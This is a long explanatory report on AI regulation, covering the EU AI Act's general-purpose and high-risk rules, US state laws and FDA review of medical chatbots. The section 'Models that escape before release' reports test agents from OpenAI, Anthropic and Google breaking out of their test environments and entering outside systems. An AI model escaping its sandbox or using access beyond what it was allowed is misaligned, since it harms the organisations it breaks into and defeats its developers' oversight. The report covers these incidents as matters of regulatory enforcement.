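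The accord applies to the companies that signed it, which avoids arguments about thresholds. It covers Nvidia, which mainly makes chips and would fall under SB 53 only if it trained a very large model of its own. But a newcomer that hasn't signed has no obligations under the accord, and nobody can fine a signatory for breaking a voluntary promise.

On the same day, President Trump signed the order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal agencies' term for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that the order left the legal definition unchanged, so statutes cover the same systems as before. The new name is confusing because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while the agencies' term also covers systems such as a bank's fraud filter.

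The administration has also tried to stop states from writing their own categories. An order of 11 December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Such an order can't override a state statute by itself, which takes an Act of Congress, a federal rule made under powers Congress has granted, or a court judgment. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes an administration proposal from July that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

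No federal statute appears to have displaced these state laws by early December 2026. SB 53 was in force, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling businesses to prepare for Colorado's Act to take effect on 1 January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had noted in May that xAI's lawsuit might delay the Act.

### Who would have to do something

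Suppose the chatbot's maker has $5 billion in revenue, trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers the chatbot in all these places.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Replaced before it took effect | Nobody |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The start-up, and probably the shop owner |
| Biden's executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | The maker, while the order lasted |
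| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Nobody |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The maker, with the full duties |
| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The maker, with the full duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | The start-up, and perhaps the maker under the compute line |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The maker, if it signed |

If the maker had used only 3.6 × 10^25 operations, its model would still exceed the EU's threshold, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to it, however many people used the chatbot.

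The laws also start to apply at different times. SB 53 applies to the maker from the start of training. Colorado's Act applies to the shop owner only when the ranking influences who gets the job, and the most useful explanation can come up to 30 days after the rejection. An applicant in Denver would learn from the shop that a chatbot had ranked her, but the maker would not have to tell the shop how well the chatbot ranks people, because the maker had not offered it for that purpose.

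None of these laws does much for the parent who asks about insulin. Colorado's Act concerns decisions about access to health care, not advice to a parent at home, and one child's overdose is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act, which Ogletree Deakins also expects to start on 1 January, does cover chatbots offered to the public. But its draft rules deal at length with users' ages and signs of suicidal thoughts, and neither topic covers a wrong dose.

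## Which models count as general-purpose in the EU, 2025 to 2026

The computing thresholds in California, New York and South Korea apply only to very large training runs. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also cover much smaller models, because they apply to any model with "significant generality", which the AI Act does not define. The company behind a popular chatbot must have had little doubt that its model qualified, but the maker of a music generator couldn't tell from the Act whether it had to provide documentation.

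### From three recitals to a number

Three of the AI Act's recitals partly clarify which models count as general-purpose. Recital 97 mostly explains how a model reaches the market, for example as a download, through a programming interface or inside its maker's own product. Recital 98 keeps the negotiators' 2023 figure of at least a billion parameters. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. The European Commission added in an early Q&A that a model could be general-purpose with only one of these kinds of output, if that kind was flexible enough.

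The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, finally contained a working test. A model is probably general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text

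The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion". A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model can qualify without meeting them if it can do a wide range. Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission thought it could not list the tasks that a general model must perform, because such models vary too much. It chose training compute because compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can estimate, though the Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy". It chose language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

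The compute figure in the April 2025 consultation draft was a tenth of the final one (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its sample models were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

The new threshold of 10^23 FLOP doesn't match the billion parameters in recital 98 very well. By the usual formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters passes the threshold only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters, almost four times the recital's figure, but its 3.3 trillion training tokens bring it to only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another example has only 600 million parameters but passes with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

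### The Commission's examples

The guidelines apply the test to a series of imaginary models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets both conditions? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes text, trained on a broad range of text from the internet | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Writes text, but performs few tasks competently | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
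| Sharpens or repairs images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Composes music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Makes sound effects and poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

The entry for image tools is odd because the test covers models that generate images *from text*, and a program that sharpens photographs may not accept any text. The Commission's conclusion that such a program is not general-purpose is still sensible, because the program does only one job.

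Most of the excluded models in the table meet both conditions and are excluded only because they perform a narrow range of tasks. The compute threshold therefore mainly spares the makers of small models from further analysis. A company whose model exceeds it still has to judge how many tasks are "a wide range", and the guidelines give no way of counting them. The guidelines do correct the fault in France's 2022 definition, which seemed to cover a program that only transcribes speech.

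### Four ways to measure generality

While the Act was still a draft, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compared four approaches to measuring the range of tasks more directly. It cites a survey in which 45% of European start-ups believed their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition, and another 13% weren't sure.

One proposal the paper discusses would have classed a system as general if people could foreseeably use it for about ten tasks on an official EU list. But it is hard to decide what counts as one task. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and a separate list of about 300 broader activities. In the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are different tasks. The EU list would also need to be kept up to date, and a developer could avoid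 the classification by keeping a system just below the threshold.

Measuring performance avoids crediting a system with tasks it does badly. For example, a simple autocomplete program can in principle write the rest of a complex report, but the result would be poor. But regulators would have to choose benchmarks and pass marks, and developers might then misrepresent what their systems can do.

Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a new task with few or no examples. Uuk and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found prompts that gave them access to the model's other abilities. A facial recognition program can't be redirected this way. But some systems without a fixed purpose also don't learn new tasks from few or no examples, so a test of adaptability would miss them.

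The paper's last approach is emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers increase a model's computation, parameters or data. Observing it is good evidence of generality, but its absence proves little, and developers can't always tell in advance which models will show it. Uuk and colleagues recommended counting a model as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches, although they preferred to use them together.

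Training compute is not one of the four approaches, which are quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. The Commission's reasoning is closest to emergence, because it also expects larger training runs to produce a wider range of abilities, but a company can calculate compute before training starts. The follow-up question, whether a model competently performs a wide range of tasks, combines quantity with performance and has no threshold for either. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account later. The guidelines don't test for adaptability, which probably best describes how a chatbot differs from a tumour detector.

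### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often adapt one another's models, and the Act doesn't specify when the adapter becomes responsible for the result. The Commission's general test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice it again relies on compute, treating a company as the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

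Suppose the start-up with the hiring tool adapts a model with 400 billion parameters that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. If the start-up trains the model further on a million job applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

which is one five-thousandth of the amount that would make it the model's provider. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the start-up would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original quantity. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today and expects more to do so later.

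A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, must use a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, while one who has to use the substitute becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth as much.

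A new provider has to document only its modification and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

The rule protects ordinary businesses from duties they could hardly perform. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. A developer can use far less than a third of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Because the rule is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that developer as a provider, but the developer would have little reason to expect it.

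A start-up can also become a model's provider without training anything if it obtains the model outside the EU from a maker who has clearly excluded EU use, and then sells a product containing it in the EU. In 2022, French negotiators had trusted such exclusions much less.

### A protein model outside the category

ESM3 is a good test of the language condition. It is a family of models for designing proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. This helps people design vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

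Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3 should be in the EU's upper tier but currently falls outside it. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If the model were in the upper tier, its provider would have to assess and reduce that risk, typically by restricting access.

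Under the Act, a model must first count as general-purpose before it can be classified as having systemic risk, so a narrow model is excluded however dangerous it is. ESM3 produces proteins rather than human language, so it fails the second condition of the Commission's test. It also somewhat resembles the excluded model of "physical systems". Yet Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for adding models to the upper tier, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The legislators apparently had such models in mind, but the Commission's test keeps them out of that tier.

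The guidelines may be more flexible than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because a model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose in exceptional cases. ESM3's abilities include generating sequences, predicting structures and annotating functions. These could be counted as "distinct tasks" or as parts of one task, protein design. Uuk and colleagues found the same problem in O*NET.

The paper's compute figure is probably wrong, and the mistake affects its argument. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. That would be ten times the Commission's threshold. The usual formula gives a very different result:

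6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Such a small model would have had to go through the data about 165 times to use 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That amount of compute fits the largest ESM3 model much better, because with 98 billion parameters it would have needed only a little over two passes.

Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the smallest model, because anyone can download it. It probably fails both of the Commission's conditions, not just the one about language. The two larger versions are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety. Dropping the language condition would therefore probably bring in the largest model, which already has some protection, but still leave out the smallest. President Biden's revoked order would have had a similar result, since its threshold for biological models was also 10^23.

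Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

1. The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3, and then use its power to add models to the upper tier.
2. It could revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language condition or by recognising models that perform many tasks within one specialised field.
3. The legislators could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose.
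4. The EU could use other laws, for example by adding biological models to its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or by including them in its planned Biotech Act.

They prefer the first two together, because the Commission can adopt both without new legislation. The third fits the problem best. A protein model is worrying because of what it can do with proteins, and it would be no safer if it could also do unrelated tasks. But an amendment would take years, and export controls don't stop misuse inside the EU.

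According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk, and that researchers have few robust ways to estimate that risk. An attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Qureshi and colleagues answer that making several steps easier raises the chance of completing all of them. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation, without experiments. Their legal argument is persuasive even if the danger is small, but the case for restricting access to ESM3 depends on evidence that nobody seems to have yet.

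### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office, which supervises model providers, has been able to demand information, test models itself and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

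The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to the press release copied in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published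 the required summary of their training data. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

The AI Office's first requests for information give little indication of how the Commission would handle a dispute over classification. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have checked for themselves whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions, so the office must already have had a view on who belonged there. It doesn't appear to have published a decision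 on a contested case by early December 2026.

Under the guidelines, a provider that contests its model's place in the upper tier can rely on forecast benchmark results as well as actual ones. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties. The provider must still meet those duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

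Disputes could also arise over how much compute a model used. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might really have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, and officials can't easily check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

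### Models that escape before release

The first public argument about the reach of these rules has been about whether a model was on the market yet, not how general it was. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office requested information about both incidents because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

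Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company could therefore argue that an agent under test was not yet legally a general-purpose model, however capable it was.

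The Commission's guidelines contain two interpretations that might extend the rules to a model before its release. The Commission regards a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and requires upper-tier providers to manage risks throughout that life. If the company later releases the model, those duties could plausibly cover the earlier tests. The Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential for a service to others or affects people's rights. A research prototype can hack a company as well as a finished product can, but neither interpretation clearly covers a prototype that its developer never releases.

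The Commission has so far spoken as if its powers were sufficient. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. But withdrawing a model from sale would do little about a prototype that was never on sale. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was assessing their replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

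## High-risk uses of general-purpose systems in the EU, 2026

The AI Act has separate rules for models, but it still classifies the products built on them by intended purpose. A chatbot's maker could therefore argue, much as Slovenia's drafters had in 2021, that a product offered for everything has no particular purpose and doesn't belong on any high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, takes nearly the opposite view. It treats a system offered for everything as also offered for hiring and the other listed uses, unless its provider consistently rules them out.

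### How the draft reads intended purpose

Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft set out the general test. The Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's own materials and defines foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. The Commission therefore wants providers to describe the uses they intend, "leaving no ambiguity".

Paragraph 12 deals with general-purpose systems. Regulators would read the provider's contracts, terms of service and usage policy together with its marketing and manuals. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them.

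The provider makes this assessment itself before release, and a supervisory authority can challenge it. Nobody needs to have used the system for hiring yet.

The provider's own words still matter most, but a foreseeable use now counts as intended unless the provider has ruled it out. Under France's good-faith exclusion clause of 2022, a disclaimer alone was also not enough, but the test was whether the provider had reason to expect misuse. The 2026 test is whether the provider contradicts itself, which an official can check by reading the provider's statements, without data on what customers do.

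The legal basis for paragraph 12 is open to challenge. The Act refers to a use "as specified" in the provider's materials, and a brochure advertising help with everyday tasks doesn't obviously specify hiring. The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, and the EU Court of Justice could decide that the Commission has interpreted the definition too broadly.

A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by requiring a person to review the output. The European Commission says that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It can matter only under Article 6(3), which exempts systems on the Annex III list that do one of four modest jobs:

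- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them
- preparing for an assessment

Sorting school applications by the grade applied for could qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them would not. It also does not cover any system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they will perform at work. Ranking job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if the shop owner rereads every application, although doing so would probably take the same shop outside California's privacy rules.

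### Three versions of one assistant

Suppose a company sells "an assistant for everyday tasks" in three versions, all built on the same model.

The first version of the assistant comes with no stated limits. It is high-risk under the draft because it can rank job applicants and employers will foreseeably ask it to. The same reasoning applies to marking exams and scoring borrowers. The company would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each of these uses, which is close to France's abandoned "possible use" rule, except that the company can avoid the requirements by stating limits. Most companies presumably will, so the draft may lead to more changes in manuals than in the chatbots themselves.

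In the second version, the terms of service forbid hiring, but an advertisement shows a restaurant manager asking the assistant to pick the best three of forty applicants. The exclusion fails because the company is promoting the use it forbids. A less blatant contradiction is harder to judge. For example, one of the hundreds of salespeople at a large software company may show a customer a slide about recruitment. The Commission wants limits to be coherent "across all materials", but it also refers to the provider's "overall presentation", which suggests that one slide wouldn't be enough to defeat the exclusion.

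The third version's documents all forbid using the assistant for hiring, and the assistant refuses to rank applicants. This version is not high-risk, provided the company also excludes the other listed uses, such as marking exams. The block does not have to be perfect. A shop owner could get around it by asking which of forty "profiles" would best suit a "team", and a very strict block would also stop a jobseeker from getting comments on her own CV.

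Paragraph 12 only requires the provider to describe the limits clearly and concretely. Unlike the Spanish presidency's draft of November 2023, it doesn't clearly require a block. A fourth version, which ranks applicants whenever somebody asks even though all its documents forbid use in hiring, would probably stay out of the high-risk category too. A regulator could argue that it "effectively provides for" the use, whatever its manual says. The final guidelines should settle this, because the third and fourth versions have the same paperwork but only the third protects applicants.

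The draft changes little for the parent who asks about insulin. Its general principles also apply to medical devices, but the assistant must first count as one, and the preamble to the Medical Device Regulation excludes general-purpose software. An assistant therefore probably doesn't become a medical device just because its maker says nothing about insulin.

### When a customer becomes the provider

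Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, any person or company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This applies to systems that have not been classified as high-risk, including general-purpose systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system.

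The rule works well when a start-up takes the third version, gets the maker to lift the block, adds a standing instruction to screen applicants and sells the result under its own name. The start-up wrote a new manual and new advertising, so it changed the product's purpose in the ordinary sense.

The shop owner who gets round the block by rewording a question is a harder case. The assistant's intended purpose is set out in the maker's documents, which the shop owner hasn't changed. On one reading, this is merely misuse, so nobody is the provider of a high-risk system and the applicants get none of the Act's protection. On the other, using the assistant to rank applicants changes its purpose, and the shop owner takes on all of a provider's duties, the same absurd result as under Slovenia's draft. In its draft, the Commission tells deployers only to be "mindful" that they may become providers.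 Separate guidelines on Article 25 are to follow, and the AI Office was still working on them in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

| Version of the assistant | Class under the draft | Who has a provider's duties if the shop owner ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No limits stated | High-risk | The maker |
| Hiring forbidden in the terms but advertised | High-risk | The maker |
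| Hiring forbidden in every document, not blocked | Probably not high-risk | The shop owner or nobody |
| Hiring forbidden in every document and blocked | Not high-risk | The shop owner or nobody |

A company that becomes a provider this way will need help from the original maker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that the maker must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Breaking these duties can now lead to a fine.

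But the maker does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted ban on using its assistant for hiring therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category and also frees the maker from having to help anyone who ignores the ban. The French draft of 2022 had the same defect.

The start-up would do better to build its tool directly on the model, which would entitle it to information under Article 53. Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That paragraph has no opt-out for a supplier that forbids high-risk uses, although such a supplier may refuse to sign.

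### Chains of agents

Companies increasingly split work among several AI agents, and a hiring tool could be split so that no single part seems to decide anything. Suppose a recruitment firm builds four agents. One puts the details from CVs into a table, one removes duplicates, one scores the candidates and one invites the top five to interviews. The Act's preamble lists the first two jobs as narrow procedural tasks, so each of those agents might be exempt by itself.

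Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the four agents count as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The whole chain is then high-risk, including the agent that removes duplicates. Splitting the scoring between an agent that rates experience and another that rates education would not change this. An agent that only archived the CVs afterwards could fall outside the system if it was genuinely separable and fed nothing into the decision. In Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, a commentator named Horion called the approach a helpful signal as agents become more common.

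The draft is less consistent about the limits of this rule. Paragraph 75 covers agents only when together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 does not repeat that condition and can be read as denying the exemption to any system in an agentic setup. A tool that finds duplicate job applications might then lose its exemption just because it exchanges data with other agents.

Neither paragraph properly covers a chain of systems that nobody planned. The shop owner might ask a general assistant to fill a vacancy, and the assistant might use one company's CV search, another's background checks and a third's scheduling agent. Under the Act, providers are supposed to classify a system before releasing it, but this combination doesn't exist until the shop owner makes the request.

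If the assistant's maker had stated no limits on its use, the maker would naturally count as the provider of the whole chain. If it had excluded hiring, responsibility might fall on the shop owner, who may not know which other agents took part. The written agreements that Article 25(4) requires can't solve the problem, because the companies would have no time to negotiate them while the assistant worked.

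### The consultation

The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July, a month longer than first planned. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose ones.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies that sell to other businesses, responded to the draft guidelines on 15 July with *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). The association objects that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). It wants the Commission to count limits in contracts and usage policies, and to give examples of sufficient limits. It also argues that any customer who puts a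 general-purpose system to a high-risk use has changed its purpose under Article 25(1)(c) and is responsible for that use.

The Act's wording gives this objection some support. Article 25(1)(c) mentions general-purpose systems that aren't classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. But they can also exist under the draft, as the third version of the assistant shows. The request for examples is reasonable. The association's own test is much too generous, because it would exempt any general-purpose system clearly presented as not specifically designed for a high-risk use, which includes nearly every chatbot. The legal work would then fall on shop owners, who know far less about the model than its maker does.

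The opposite danger is that makers will use disclaimers to avoid the high-risk rules. A well-advised company can remove recruitment from its advertisements, prohibit that use in every document, and still sell an assistant that ranks applicants on request. The draft would then apply mainly to careless companies.

CDT Europe, a digital rights group, pointed out that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider never intended this, and asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes over the provider's responsibilities. The CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the group also found several of the draft's exclusions too broad and wanted more attention to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer even when the decision is formally theirs.

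The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December. It had planned to do so by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The delay matters less than it might have, because the high-risk duties now apply later too. Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. A European Parliament research note gives 29 May as the date the legislators adopted it, but the EU's Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June, signature on 8 July and publication on 24 July. The regulation entered into force three days after publication.

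| Type of high-risk system | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators blamed the postponement partly on the lack of technical standards showing companies in detail how to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. The Commission had wanted the start of the duties to depend on when standards and guidance were available, but CERRE notes that the legislators chose fixed dates.

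Until December 2027, high-risk duties for hiring will not apply even to an assistant with no stated limits on its use. Most systems already on the market by then will remain exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption suits machines that don't change after they leave the factory, but if a provider updates its chatbot every few weeks, someone will have to decide which update is significant.

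The regulation also concentrates supervision in the Commission's AI Office. The office alone now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. National authorities still supervise certain areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts, regulated products, and some systems supplied by banks or the police.

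This lets the officials who can question a company about its model examine the chatbot too. They can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose fines. But supervision depends on company ownership, so a national authority supervises the start-up's hiring tool while the AI Office supervises the assistant built on the same model. If the model's maker bought the start-up, the AI Office would take over supervision of the hiring tool, even if its software stayed the same. The shop owner stays under national supervision in either case. A national authority that suspects the assistant's maker of an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

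The third change settles part of a dispute over products that already have their own safety laws. The legislators decided that most of the AI Act would no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, both sets of rules still apply. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because the product's own law protects people at least as well.

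The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the two ways in which a product can bring an AI system into the high-risk category. A chatbot that only explains a machine's menus to its operator is user assistance, so it isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If it would, the chatbot is a safety component whatever purpose its maker has given it. Annex III has no similar test for hiring, so a maker that consistently forbids the use of its assistant in hiring can stay out of the high-risk category no matter how badly the assistant ranks applicants.

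## How regulators propose to evaluate open-ended medical AI, 2024 to 2026

Once a product falls into a regulated category, its maker has to show that it works. The maker of the wrist-fracture detector could count its right and wrong answers on a large set of X-rays. A chatbot that gives medical advice accepts any question in any wording, so nobody can test them all. Since 2024 the FDA has been asking what evidence could replace such a count for these chatbots. By December 2026 it had published an outline of a method but no rules, and one company had won clearance for a conversational product by keeping the conversation separate from the medical decision.

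### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA put the problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA pointed out that developers typically can't know everything in a generative model's training data.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted companies to describe a device's specific uses, the setting for each and whether a person would check the output. It also wanted figures on how often the device produces fabricated information, how serious its errors are and how consistent its answers are. The committee recognised that a company building on someone else's model might struggle to supply all this, and thought a plan for monitoring the device after sale would be especially important in such cases.

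A year later the FDA asked the committee to discuss a hypothetical therapy chatbot built on a large language model (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). Doctors would prescribe it to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The committee saw a benefit for patients in places with few therapists. But it wanted a doctor to examine each patient first, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause similar symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse. It also wanted companies to make sure the product's function didn't drift from its intended use.

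The FDA then widened the product's purpose in three steps. First, people with a diagnosis could buy it without a prescription. Second, the chatbot would diagnose depression with no professional involved. Third, it would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness.

The committee was more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It wanted the wider versions tested in long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators, and suggested that an autonomous version might have to perform as well as one that involved a human. If the company wanted to include children, the committee thought it should develop the product separately for each age group.

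Each step would also make a trial harder to design. Researchers can recruit people with major depression and measure whether their symptoms ease. But people who have simply been feeling sad may be depressed, bereaved or physically ill, and one measure of success won't suit them all. Monitoring would get harder too. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that one committee member wanted regular feedback on any patient he had prescribed the chatbot to, but if people buy it without a prescription, no prescriber can receive that feedback.

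### UpDoc and the narrow function

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025, about twelve weeks after receiving the application. It works as follows:

1. A doctor or other professional enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose.
2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, chat or voice.
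3. A separate part of the software applies the professional's rules and calculates the next dose.
4. The app tells the patient the new dose. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

A dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless the professional sets another limit. A patient on 30 units could therefore get a new dose between 24 and 36 units, whatever they told the app.

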